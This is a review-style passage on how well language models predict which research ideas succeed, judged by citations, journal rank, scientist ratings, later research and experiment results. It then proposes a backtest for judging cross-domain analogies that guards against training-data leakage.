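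## Whether models can pick the research ideas that succeed

Language models propose far more research ideas than anyone can try, so several groups have tested whether models can also pick out the good ones. The groups define a good idea differently. Some use citation counts or journal rank, while others use scientists' opinions of the idea, what the field went on to study, or the result of an experiment. Models do well by some of these definitions but no better than guessing by others.

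These studies test models on research ideas in general and don't isolate cross-domain analogies. Most of the ideas adjust or combine methods within one field. A model that does well on them shows some ability to judge research ideas, but it may still be unable to tell whether an analogy between two distant fields will be productive.

### Citations and journal rank

In the largest test, a model read the titles and abstracts of two papers from the same field and about the same time, and had to pick the one with far more citations. For *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) formed 720,341 such pairs from 2.1 million papers published through 2024.

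They trained several open models for this by reinforcement learning. For each pair, the model reasoned its way to a choice several times, earning 1 point for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one. Training then made the attempts that scored above the average for that pair more likely.

To stop models from favouring whichever paper came first, the test presented each pair in both orders and gave credit only if the model was right both times. A model that always picked the first paper would score 0, and one that guessed at random each time would score 25 percent. One small model scored 5 percent before training and 62 percent afterwards, so it probably learned in part to ignore the order. The best model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, scored much higher than that small model before training.

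| What the judge had to predict | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers through 2024 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Review scores at a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Mathematics citations, trained on computer science only | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Physics citations, trained on computer science only | 64.4% | 70.9% |
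| Citations in other fields, trained on computer science only | 63.9% | 71.2% |

The judge remained accurate on papers from after its training period. Its training on computer science carried over only partly to other fields, since training on all fields raised its physics score to 81.2 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 81.6 percent on the first test without this training, so a general model already had most of the ability.

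Fame and fashion don't fully explain the result, because the improvement remained when both papers were linked to the same faculty member, and also when they were on closely matched topics. A more serious weakness is that the judge reads a finished abstract, which normally reports what the researchers found. The abstract therefore shows that the work succeeded well enough to write up, which is information that someone choosing among untested ideas doesn't have.

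Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object that citations take years to build up and depend on author networks and journal prestige. They used the journal's rank as the measure instead. Experts sorted 19 management journals into four tiers, and the researchers reduced 120 recent articles to short pitches with only the research question and its theoretical framing. The judge had to name the tier of each pitch's journal, so random guessing would score 25 percent.

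| Judge of the management pitches | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Eleven leading models, average | 31.1% |
| Journal editors and board members, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Best fine-tuned model | 59.2% |

A fine-tuned model has had further training on examples of the task, in this case 4,479 earlier pitches with their tiers. Gong and colleagues repeated the experiment in seven other social sciences. The best fine-tuned model scored between 55.0 percent in public administration and 85.5 percent in psychology, while two leading models without fine-tuning averaged about 32 percent.

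Removing the results makes this test closer to a real forecast than the citation test. But a tier consists of a few journals, each of which tends to publish certain subjects and a certain style of theory, and a model could learn these patterns from thousands of examples without learning what makes an idea good. Gong and colleagues reply that quite different models learned the same thing, so the signal must be in the data. That is probably right, but the models would also agree if they had all learned the journals' preferences.

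The comparison with experts is also less striking than it looks, because the experts' majority vote is a weak standard to beat. Each pitch had only about three expert ratings, and the raters hardly agreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.03 to 0.05 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

### The opinion of scientists

For *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 121,640 preprints (papers posted online without waiting for peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. A model extracted the puzzle each paper addressed and removed the paper's own hypotheses. Twenty-six language models then proposed hypotheses, and the paper's authors rated five of these for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and said whether they would adopt them. 6,749 scientists returned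 25,139 sets of ratings.

The scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own. They considered such ideas less novel but more feasible and more probable, and they were more willing to adopt them. Their willingness to adopt an idea depended more than twice as much on how probable they rated it as on its feasibility or novelty. This preference may be partly justified, because an author who has just confirmed a hypothesis has good reason to think a similar one is likely. But an idea borrowed from a distant field will seldom resemble the author's own, so such ratings would tend to penalize cross-domain analogies whether or not they are productive.

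Models were poor at predicting these ratings. Bao and colleagues gave three models the same instructions the scientists had received, and no model's scores correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any question. A correlation of 0.35 accounts for about 12 percent of the variation in the scientists' scores. The models rated most ideas slightly above the middle of the scale, and encouraging them to use extreme scores made little difference.

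Fine-tuning helped here too. After training on the scientists' ratings, a fairly small model predicted which of two biology hypotheses a scientist had rated higher with 69 percent accuracy for novelty, 62 percent for feasibility and 67 percent for probability. For comparison, when one reviewer of conference papers prefers one submission to another, a second reviewer agrees 61 percent of the time. The tasks differ, but this suggests that human opinion is too inconsistent for any model to predict very accurately.

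In an earlier survey, more than 100 research group leaders rated how interesting they found over 4,400 research ideas tailored to them. Gu and Krenn (2024), in *Interesting Scientific Idea Generation using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs*, generated the ideas with SciMuse, a system that uses 58 million papers and a language model. A workshop version of the study, *Generation and Human-Expert Evaluation of Interesting Research Ideas*, reports that a program could predict this interest with high precision from fairly little data. A group leader's interest matters in practice because it helps decide what the group works on. But nobody carried out the ideas as part of the survey, so it does not show whether the interesting ones would have worked.

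### What researchers did next

Another approach is to give a model only the literature up to some date and compare its choices with what researchers published afterwards. *IdeaTaste* gives agents the literature in four areas of computing through 2025, has them write proposals, and looks for matching ideas in papers from 2026. It compares five parts of each idea, including the problem, the motivation, the proposed approach and the research plan, and gives rare matches more weight. It found that groups of agents reached about 18 percent of the human level in matching later ideas.

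The human level is low because it measures how often the 2026 papers match one another. In machine learning systems, 28 percent of the papers shared a problem with another paper in the comparison, but only 4 percent shared an approach. The agents also did better on problems and motivations than on approaches. They came closer to the human level in the literature they cited, where they reached about 26 percent of that level. The test mainly measures how well agents propose ideas, and a model that fails to think of an approach might still recognise a good one.

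The researchers also checked whether the unmatched proposals were overlooked opportunities. Eleven reviewers scored proposals and real papers without knowing which were which.

| Expected success, out of 100 | Human papers | AI proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Documents with a counterpart on the other side | 69.0 | 54.2 |
| Documents without one | 72.4 | 46.6 |

*IdeaTaste* concludes that agents' proposals with no human counterpart are mostly weaker ideas. But human papers that no agent anticipated scored slightly higher than other human papers, so being unlike other work was a sign of a weaker idea only among these agents' proposals. The scores are opinions about what would work.

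Matching also favors broad forecasts, because they fit more papers than precise ones do. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) found that one model with high matching scores also made broader forecasts. A stricter matching rule did not settle whether the model had anticipated the research.

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, avoid that problem by predicting exact combinations of concepts. They used a language model to break papers about language models into short statements of method, then grouped similar statements into "idea atoms". The papers from before 2025 gave 191 atoms, which can form 1,143,135 sets of three. A small model learned which atoms tend to occur in the same paper. It scores the coherence of a set S as

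C(S) = (1/|S|) × Σ log p(next atom | atoms so far)

where |S| is the number of atoms in the set and the sum runs over them. A set scores high if each atom is a likely companion for those before it.

Artiles and colleagues compared the 10,000 highest-scoring sets, less than 1 percent of the total, with the 2,424 sets in papers from 2025. Their list contained 762 of the 2025 sets, 35.9 times as many as the roughly 21 expected in a random list of the same length.

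Most of this success came from combinations that researchers had already used.

| Combinations in 2025 papers | Total | Recovered | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already together in an earlier paper | 1,013 | 733 | 72% |
| Never together before | 1,411 | 29 | 2% |

For the new combinations, 29 is only 2.35 times the number expected by chance. The model can predict which existing lines of work will continue, but has only a slight ability to predict new ones. All the atoms come from research on language models, so even the new combinations are not cross-domain.

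Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) covered more of science in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, turning 4,760 advances published between January 2024 and March 2026 into questions. On questions about work published after its training data ended, GPT-5.4 was right 79 percent of the time when asked which of four approaches had led to an advance. But it was right only 49 percent of the time, no better than guessing, when asked whether a particular advance would happen by a certain date. When it had to propose an approach without being given options, graders scored its answers only 3.3 out of 10 for resemblance to what researchers did.

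These results support the distinction between judging plausibility and forecasting success, though the yes-or-no questions are a harsh test. One question was whether, by December 2025, a method would show that a certain kind of opioid drug strengthened pain relief in mice without further effects on breathing or the heart. GPT-5.4 answered no because such a specific finding was unlikely to appear by that date. This reasoning was sensible, but the correct answer was yes because the question came from a published paper. GPT-5.4 did about equally badly on advances from before its training data ended, even though that data might have included the answers. Its low score therefore probably reflects the form of the questions as well as poor forecasting.

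### The results of experiments

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could predict the results of experiments, which are the most direct test of whether an idea works. The models were given descriptions of two competing methods from AI papers, with the results removed, and had to pick the one that had performed better on a set of standard tests. The researchers' system combined a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on 6,000 older pairs, with a program that searched for and summarised relevant earlier papers.

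| Test | Fine-tuned system | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1,585 pairs from recent papers | 77% | GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning: about 52% |
| 45 pairs on language processing | 64.4% | Majority vote of five experts: 48.9% |
| 33 unpublished ideas, each paired with a standard method | 63.6% | None |

Other leading models of the time also scored near 50 percent, or about chance, without fine-tuning. This test again counted an answer as wrong if it changed with the order of the two ideas, so these scores may slightly understate how well the models could pick the more successful idea.

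The last two rows are based on small samples. The system was right on 29 of the 45 language-processing pairs (64 percent) and the experts on 22 (49 percent). Counting only the best expert on each topic, chosen once the results were known, raises the human score to 60 percent. On the unpublished ideas the system got 21 of 33 right, and random guessing would do at least that well about 8 percent of the time.

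Wen and colleagues looked for shortcuts that could explain the system's high score on published pairs. A new method usually beats older ones in the paper that introduces it, so a judge could score well by picking whichever idea looked newer. But the system was about as accurate when the older idea had won. Adding the name of a famous laboratory to the losing idea didn't mislead it either. It did favour specialised ideas, and was about 81 percent accurate when the more specialised idea had won and 62 percent when it had lost. The sample remains a problem, because most of the losing ideas were good enough for someone to use as a comparison.

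*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) supports the finding about fine-tuning. It used 11,488 pairs of ideas from public rankings of AI methods and found that fairly small fine-tuned models could outperform much larger general ones at picking the better idea.

General models have since improved at a related task. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models propose 288 changes to working programs for eight machine-learning problems, then tested every change. Five models, none fine-tuned for the task, predicted the new score from the existing program, its score and the proposed change. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether a change would help or hurt in 82 percent of cases, and its predictions explained 49 percent of the variation in the results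 (R² = 0.49).

R² also indicates how useful a model is for choosing among many ideas. If predictions and results both follow a bell curve, the idea a model ranks first beats the average idea by, on average, √R² times as much as the best idea does. That fraction is 70 percent for Opus 5.5 (√0.49) and 36 percent for Kimi K3, the weakest of the five.

Opus 5.5's forecasts are slightly too bold. When it predicts a gain one unit larger, the actual gain is only about 0.8 units larger on average. Bansal and colleagues report instead that every model underestimates large effects, because a line fitted to Opus 5.5's predictions rises by only 0.61 for each unit of actual change. But a forecaster who is unsure should hedge towards the average, which flattens this line. The slope of actual change against predicted change is more useful. The two slopes multiply to R², so the second is 0.49/0.61, or about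 0.8.

The task was probably easier than it would be in a laboratory, because the researchers asked for half of the changes to make the program worse while still seeming plausible. In ordinary research every proposal is meant to improve something, so the results are closer together and harder to rank. Accuracy also varied between problems, with Opus 5.5 reaching an R² of 0.94 for detecting toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds.

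Two other possible problems were small. Models did not favour their own ideas, and when two models each implemented the same 66 ideas, 58 gave nearly the same result. The prediction therefore depended mostly on the idea rather than on which model implemented it.

Records of past experiments can improve such forecasts. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used more than 2,600 experiments from nine areas of AI development. Knowledge from earlier experiments in the same area raised the correlation between predicted and actual rankings by 0.27. When models used that knowledge to choose which experiments to run, the best improvement they found was 15.8 percent larger. With knowledge from other areas, the best improvement was 11.6 percent larger.

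Additional reading seems to help less. In *rTaste* (2026), six models each read a recent paper, proposed small experiments, forecast whether each experiment would pass a threshold the model had set, and ranked the experiments. Models that did their own searches did not forecast measurably better than the same models given only the original paper and the experimental plans. The study did not compare the models with people, and it ran each condition only once.

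In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) provide the clearest evidence that an idea can look better than it is. They recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas for getting better answers from language models by changing the instructions. An AI system had written 24 of the ideas and human experts 19. Each researcher received a random idea on a topic they had chosen and spent about 100 hours on it. Reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from then scored the finished projects from 1 to 10, and Si, Hashimoto and Yang compared these scores with earlier ratings of the ideas alone.

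| Average score | Before the work | After the work |
|---|---|---|
| AI ideas, overall | 5.38 | 3.41 |
| Human ideas, overall | 4.60 | 3.97 |
| AI ideas, effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Human ideas, effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 |

The AI ideas scored clearly higher than the human ideas before the work, but their scores then fell significantly more on every measure. They ended up below the human ideas, although that difference could be due to chance in a sample of 43. For most measures, an idea's score before the work was only weakly correlated with its score afterwards. The AI ideas that had seemed most exciting tended to end up as less exciting projects.

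The reviewers' comments help explain the change. Those who saw only an idea often assumed that it would work. One wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Reviewers who saw results noticed weak performance, missing comparisons and high computing requirements. For six of the AI ideas, the researchers also replaced the planned evaluations by human volunteers with automatic scoring to save time and money, but leaving those six out did not change the conclusion. The AI ideas came from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so newer models may produce ideas that do better when tested, but the finding about reviewers is less likely to be out of date.

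### Why the measures disagree

These studies measure different kinds of success, and the same idea can succeed by one measure and fail by another. Gamow's liquid drop model, for example, would have done poorly in an experimental test in 1930 but well in a test based on later research.

| Measure of success | One of the better results | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 83% of pairs from 2025 | The judge sees finished work, and citations measure attention |
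| Journal rank | 59% over four tiers in management | May reflect what particular journals like |
| Scientists' opinion | 69% of pairs, for novelty in biology | Scientists favour ideas like their own |
| Later research | 36 times chance, but 2 to 3 times for new combinations | Rewards ideas that others would have had anyway |
| Experiments | 82% for whether a change helps or hurts | Small changes within one field, judged by immediate results |

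The percentages are not comparable across tests. Random guessing is right half the time when the task is to choose between two ideas, but only a quarter of the time when it is to place an idea in one of four tiers. Some tests also count an answer as wrong if it changes with the order of the options. The judges get different amounts of information too. A finished abstract reveals the most, a plan less, and a pitch without its methods the least. Tests based on published papers leave out most failures, so a judge that can rank those papers may be no use for spotting an idea that will never lead to one.

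The most informative studies apply two measures to the same ideas. Si and colleagues found little relationship between opinions of an idea before an experiment and opinions after it. In *IdeaTaste*, the model that matched the most human ideas received the lowest ratings from reviewers. By contrast, Tong and colleagues found that training a model on citations also improved its predictions of review scores and online attention. Citations, review scores and attention seem to have much in common, perhaps because all three measure how people receive a finished paper. They are less closely related to whether an untested idea will work.

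Results also conflict on whether written reasoning helps. Wen and colleagues improved GPT-4.1 by training it on the correct answers alone, while training it on its own reasoning left it at chance. Gong and colleagues likewise found that models trained to reason did worse than models trained only to name the tier. But Tong and colleagues got good results from models trained to reason, and in Bansal and colleagues' test the strongest models did better the longer they reasoned. Perhaps reasoning helps only when the model already understands the task well enough to reason soundly, though none of these studies tests that explanation.

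None of the measures fully captures what makes an analogy productive, because none tests whether the result would have come just as soon without it. When proposals are scored by how well they match later research, a proposal does well if it closely resembles a paper that people published independently a few months later, even though the field evidently did not need the model in that case. An analogy that nobody else would have found for twenty years would score zero.

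### Whether early judgement cuts exploration short

If any of these judges decides which ideas people try, it will tend to reject those that look strange or unpromising at first, however accurate it is. Some of those ideas may be the most valuable. A careful judge could have turned down both the liquid drop model and natural selection in their early years.

Evidence on how people and models judge ideas partly supports this objection. Scientists in Bao and colleagues' survey gave much more weight to probability than to novelty, and a judge trained on such ratings will learn to do the same. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that language models' reviews focus on technical validity, with less attention to novelty than in expert reviews. Bao and colleagues add that standards change as a field develops. They think a model can learn a community's current taste, but that learning how the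 community revises it is harder.

Artiles and colleagues' study shows what a deliberate push towards unfamiliar ideas costs. A second model estimated how close each combination of atoms was to the work of existing groups of researchers. They called a combination unavailable if no group was well placed to think of it, and ranked combinations by

(1 − β) × coherence + β × unavailability

with both scores put on the same scale. A higher β favours ideas that are further from anyone's current work. The list always contained 10,000 combinations.

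| β | 2025 combinations recovered | Of these, never together before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 762 | 29 |
| 0.4 | 453 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 31 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

A moderate push toward exploration yielded 11 more of the new combinations but 320 fewer of the familiar ones. A stronger push yielded fewer of both. The test probably makes exploration look worse than it is, because it covers only one year, and an idea that no group is ready to pursue may take much longer to appear in print.

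The objection does not show that people should avoid early judgement. A laboratory that cannot try every idea has to reject some, and choosing at random would reject good ideas too. The value of a forecast depends on how much is lost by rejecting a good idea, compared with the effort of trying it. There is little reason to rely on a forecast when a trial takes little effort, but one that is only somewhat better than chance can still save a lot of work when trials are demanding. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose experiments, makes the related point that a researcher who can predict a result does not need to spend computing time on it.

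If nobody tries the ideas a judge rejects, nobody learns which of them would have worked, and any later judge trained on the results will have data only on approved ideas. *rTaste* avoids this by attempting every proposed experiment, whatever its rank. A laboratory could do something similar on a smaller scale by trying a random sample of the ideas it ranks low. This is practical for machine-learning experiments that take a few hours, but much less so for an analogy that would take years to develop.

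## How to test a model's judgement of analogies

Existing tests score research ideas in general, but a test of how well a model judges cross-domain analogies could reuse many of their methods. The design proposed here combines those methods, and nobody appears to have run it as a whole. Its core is a backtest, in which a judge sees analogies as they stood on a past date, predicts which will be productive, and is scored on what happened later.

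### What the judge sees

Each item has a target problem, a source, an explicit mapping and a proposed transfer, which is the inference or method that would carry over. One analogy that the system of Shen and colleagues generated could become this item:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Date | 2026 |
| Target problem | Locate sources of activity in the brain from sensors outside the head |
| Source | Seismology |
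| Paired objects | Active brain region and earthquake; brain tissue and the earth's crust and mantle; electrical signal and seismic wave |
| Shared relations | A hidden source sends out waves, uneven material weakens them, and sensors outside record a mixture |
| Proposed transfer | A method that locates neighbouring earthquakes by comparing how long their waves take to reach the same stations |

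A judge can spot a flaw in an analogy between seismology and the brain only if the test item states which method is being transferred. Suppose the method is comparing the travel times of waves from two neighbouring earthquakes to the same station. The waves follow nearly the same path, so the comparison cancels most of the error that comes from not knowing the rock in between. But electric fields spread through the head almost instantly, which leaves hardly any delays to compare. A judge who saw only "brain" and "seismology" would have to rate a vague resemblance.

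A test item must contain only information available on its date, and its wording must be final before anyone looks at the later literature. Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, applied these rules to questions about the atmospheres of planets around other stars. One question was first worded as if a certain planet were known to have very little water. Editors changed it to a question about whether the low figure was real or an artefact of the analysis, and three later studies found that it was an artefact. Mao argues that the edit did not give away the answer, but acknowledges that the editors knew the later literature. The safest person to write items about analogies is someone who doesn't know the outcome and works only from documents of the time.

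### Productive cases, failures and foils

The productive cases should include obscure ones, because the famous ones will be in any model's training data. Papers whose methods were openly borrowed from another field are a good source. A case counts only if the result would have come later or not at all without the analogy. As a rough check, a case fails if another group reached the same result without the analogy within, say, two years.

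Failed analogies are harder to find because researchers seldom publish them. Rejected or unfinished grant projects, laboratory notebooks and the logs of AI agents that tried an idea could supply some. An analogy that nobody took up doesn't count as a failure, since it may still work. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* makes the same point about forecasts that match no later paper.

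Foils fill the gaps. A foil is an unproductive analogy made or chosen to resemble a productive one, so that a judge cannot succeed by a shortcut. Two kinds are easy to make:

- A scrambled mapping keeps the source and the wording but changes the pairs. In the seismology item, brain tissue might correspond to the seismic wave and the electrical signal to the earth's crust.
- A wrong source is about as far from the target as the right one but lacks the relevant structure. The way glaciers carve valleys might be as remote from neuroscience as seismology is, but it involves no hidden source to locate.

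The analogies being compared should be equally distant. Liu and colleagues found that people rate ideas from distant sources as more original, and a model might simply do the same. *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (2026), which tests whether models can explain something from a requested perspective, shows that such matching is possible. Its wrong answers are true and nearly as similar in meaning to the question as the right ones.

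Foils can still differ from real cases in style. *G-IdiomAlign* (2026), a test of matching idioms across languages, checked for this by giving a model only the answer options, without the question. The model picked the right one 35.7 percent of the time, close to the 33.3 percent expected by chance. The equivalent check for analogies is to show the judge only the proposed transfer. If the judge still beats chance, it may be recognising a well-known method or a more confident style of writing.

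Foils and real failures need separate scores. A judge can reject a scrambled mapping if it understands structure, but it also needs some knowledge of both fields to reject a wrong source. Only the comparison with real failures that once looked promising tests whether the judge can forecast success. A model that scored 95 percent against foils but 52 percent against failures would be nearly useless for choosing research, even though it was good at analogy.

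### Choosing an outcome

No single outcome suits every analogy.

| Outcome | When it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a direct trial | Borrowed methods that take hours or weeks to try | Counts slow successes as failures |
| Inference confirmed or refuted | Analogies that predict a specific fact | Misses useful methods based on false comparisons |
| Method still in use ten years later | Analogies that may sustain a research programme | Rewards misleading ideas that became entrenched |
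| Later papers on the same question | Large numbers of cases | Rewards popular subjects |
| Verdict of experts | Cases with no other record | Measures opinion |

A direct trial is best where it is practical, because it doesn't depend on whether other researchers took an interest. Mao's results show that such interest can be a weak measure. Mao took a fixed set of questions based on papers from before 2021 and had a model compare them with papers from 2021 to 2026. Even when the questions came from putting randomly chosen findings into a fixed template, later papers addressed 73 percent of them to some degree and answered 11 percent.

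The labels were also unreliable. A professional team and a second human annotator each sorted 90 questions into answered, partly addressed, posed again but still open, and ignored. Their agreement was only 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Agreement between two leading models was 0.60, but neither model's agreement with the professional team exceeded 0.21. Agreement between models is therefore poor evidence that their labels are right. When Mao gave the labelling model the later papers for a different question, it still labelled the original question as addressed 20 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent when it had the correct papers.

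An analogy test should use narrow conditions that an assessor can check, such as "the borrowed method had a lower error than the standard method on data it had not seen". Two people should label a sample independently before anyone scores a model, because a model's accuracy means very little if the two people can't agree on which analogies were productive.

### Keeping the answers from the model

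A model's training text ends at a cutoff date and may describe the outcome of any analogy settled before then. This contamination lets a model score well from memory. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that telling a model to ignore events after a given date does not reliably remove its knowledge of them, especially when that knowledge bears on the question only indirectly.

The best protection is to use cases whose outcomes came after the model's training cutoff. *HindSight* (2026) gets the dates the wrong way round. It scores research ideas against papers published after June 2023 but uses a model whose cutoff was December 2023, so the model may have read the first six months of the papers it was supposed to predict. The paper calls this six-month gap a safety margin. Even with the dates in the right order, few analogies succeed or fail within a year, so very recent cases come mostly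 from fields with fast experiments, such as machine learning.

For older cases, a tester can disguise the names of people, places, substances and theories. Researchers have used this method in finance, where a model may recall how a company's shares performed from its name alone. The method is less suited to analogies, because a model can recognise a case from its structure. It will probably recognise Priestley's analogy from the inverse square force and the hollow shell, even without his name. The tester could remove those details too, but a judge needs them to assess the analogy.

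A third protection is to test whether the model already knows how each analogy turned out. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) uses two probes for knowledge of historical events. The first prompts the model to explain an event and give its year. The second measures how probable a description of the event is under the model, which can reveal knowledge missing from its answers. An analogy test could prompt the model for the outcome of each analogy, and also compare the probabilities it assigns to true and false accounts of that outcome. Any case the model recalls should be dropped or scored separately. A case may still be contaminated when neither probe detects recall, because even a faint memory can raise a score.

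Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, work out how much. Suppose the model would honestly forecast a probability H, the outcome Y is 1 for success or 0 for failure, and memory pulls the forecast a fraction w of the way towards the outcome:

forecast = (1 − w) × H + w × Y

The Brier score, the standard penalty for a forecast, is the square of the forecast's distance from the outcome. If remembering the outcome moves a model's forecast a fraction w of the way towards it, the penalty is multiplied by (1 − w)². For example, a model that doesn't remember the outcome and gives a successful analogy a 20 percent chance gets a penalty of 0.8² = 0.64. If memory moves that forecast halfway to the outcome, to 60 percent, the penalty falls by three-quarters, to 0.4² = 0.16.

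The effect is largest when the outcome was surprising and many texts described it, as with the most famous productive analogies. A high rating for the liquid drop model of the nucleus in a test dated 1930 is therefore almost no evidence of good judgement.

### How well backtests resist leakage

Recent experiments show that leakage occurs, varies widely and is hard to rule out. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) split models' explanations of their forecasts into separate claims, dated each claim, and estimated how much it influenced the forecast. They then calculated what share of the total influence came from claims that nobody could have known at the time.

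| Condition | Outcomes before the models' cutoffs | Outcomes after the cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to respect the date | 1.0–5.2% | 0.2–0.6% |
| Web search limited by date | 4.7–13.1% | 16.7–18.5% |
| Search, with every claim checked | 0.8–1.8% | 2.7–4.2% |

The ranges cover three models. Adding a web search increased leakage even though the search was limited by date, because pages can carry the wrong date or change after publication. An analogy test should therefore supply a fixed set of documents instead of a search engine. Checking every claim removed most of the leakage and made forecasts only slightly less accurate, but it can detect only what a model writes down. A model might choose an analogy because it remembers the outcome, then justify the choice with an argument that was available at the time. This is a particular risk with productive analogies, since there was usually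 a good argument for them from the start.

Zhang and Stadie planted leaks to measure their effect on scores. They trained two copies of a Qwen model on the same news-style documents, except that only one copy's documents stated how events had turned out. The copy trained on the outcomes did better as the number of these documents per question increased. With 64 documents per question, its average penalty was 0.063 lower than the other copy's. The advantage was 0.128 on the hardest fifth of the questions and 0.010 on the easiest fifth.

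Testers often look for leakage by comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that this check fails. They tested five leading models only on questions resolved after their cutoffs, so none could have memorised an answer, and four still did significantly better on the older questions. Models have more information about the world as it was near their cutoff, which helps them with questions from about that time even without leakage. A model that does no better on older questions may still have leakage, because other differences between old and new questions can mask it.

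Measuring the leakage requires an outside reference, such as a second model whose training data cannot include any of the outcomes. If the tested model is 9 percentage points more accurate on cases settled before its cutoff than on later ones, and the second model's gap on the same cases is 5 points, the estimated leakage is the remaining 4 points. The second model can be less accurate overall, but without leakage, both models' accuracy must differ by the same amount between the earlier and later cases. When Zhang and Stadie used the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo as the reference, the estimated leakage was larger than with a well-matched model.

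Tests with better references showed no significant leakage at the cutoffs of most of the leading models tested. The exception was GPT-5.5, whose advantage over archived forecasts by related models was 0.078 larger just before its December 2025 cutoff than just after. The other models may still have some leakage, because the tests could easily have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.1.

Studies of research ideas have found less sign of leakage. Mao had GPT-4.1 propose questions from literature ending in 2010, 2015, 2020 and 2024. Later papers answered 14.7 percent of its questions when the following years were in its training data and 16.0 percent when they were not. In *IdeaTaste*, the two models trained before 2026 matched more 2026 research than newer models that might have read it. By Zhang and Stadie's reasoning, the similar rates in Mao's study cannot rule out leakage. The models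 in *IdeaTaste* also differ in many ways besides training date. Both studies had models propose research, but judging a named analogy is closer to answering a forecasting question, where remembering the outcome helps directly.

Some researchers avoid the problem by training models only on old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on English text from before 1931, which in principle could judge the liquid drop model without knowing about nuclear fission. But some later text got into the training data, and the model knows a few details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. Luo and colleagues filtered the training text for their 1913 model more strictly. On a set of hard school science questions, where guessing would score about 25 percent, the 1913 model scored 27.9 percent, the pre-1931 model 35.6 percent and a small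 modern model 51.6 percent. Neither old-text model therefore knows enough science to be a useful judge.

Dated models also exist for recent years. Kelly (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, presents one for each year from 2013 to 2024, and *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) includes one whose training data ends in 1999. These models are also small (Kelly's have at most 4 billion parameters), but they could serve as references for estimating leakage in models of similar size. For a leading model, a backtest on old cases gives at best a rough upper limit on its judgement. Leakage normally raises scores, so a poor score would be informative, and a good one would justify a test on newer cases.

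### Baselines and scores

A model's score means little unless it is compared with simple baselines. One baseline should rank analogies only by the distance between source and target, once from near to far and once from far to near. Another should use citation history, such as how often the two fields already cite each other and how prominent the borrowed method is. It must use only the citation counts available when the analogy was proposed. Mao's citation baseline used current counts, which gave it an unfair advantage because papers that proved important had since collected citations.

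A program with no language model is also useful because it hasn't been trained on later papers. Mao wrote one that found papers disagreeing about the same planet and used a template to turn each disagreement into a question. Later papers answered 25 percent of its questions, compared with 15 percent of those GPT-4.1 proposed directly, though that gap could be due to chance. For analogies, the Structure-Mapping Engine's score could serve the same purpose.

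Human experts should see the same items as the model, under the same time limit. Like the model, they may remember how past cases turned out, so the fairest comparison uses recent or obscure ones. Few people know both fields well, so it makes sense to pair a specialist in the source field with one in the target field.

Pairwise accuracy, one of three scores that cover the main uses of a judge, is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the productive analogy. The two analogies in a pair should address similar problems and date from about the same time, as in the paper pairs of Tong and colleagues. The test should present each pair in both orders.

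Calibration measures whether analogies given a 10 percent chance succeed about 10 percent of the time. If only 2 percent of analogies are productive, a model that gives every analogy a 2 percent chance is perfectly calibrated and has an excellent Brier score of 0.0196, but its forecasts don't help anyone choose between analogies. Testers should therefore compare a model's Brier score with the score of this constant forecast. They also need to correct probabilities from a test with equal numbers of successes and failures. An 80 percent chance in such a test means odds of 4 to 1. Where only 2 percent of analogies succeed, the starting odds are 20 to 980, and multiplying them by 4 gives odds of 80 to 980, or a chance of about 7.5 percent.

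The third score, success among the top choices, is closest to what a laboratory needs. A laboratory that can run only five trials would want to know how many of the judge's top five choices succeed, and how many successes to expect from five random choices.

### What a judge is worth when successes are rare

The value of a judge depends heavily on the base rate, the share of analogies that are productive. Suppose 20 of 1,000 analogies are productive. A judge with 80 percent sensitivity recognises 16 of the 20. With 90 percent specificity, it correctly rejects 90 percent of the other 980 and wrongly passes 98. Only 16 of the 114 analogies it passes, or 14 percent, are productive. Someone choosing at random needs 50 trials per success on average, and someone who tries only the analogies the judge passed needs about 7.

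| Productive, per 1,000 | Passed by the judge | Productive among those passed | Trials per success at random | Trials per success with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 170 | 80 | 10 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 114 | 16 | 50 | 7.1 |
| 1 | About 101 | 0.8 | 1,000 | 126 |

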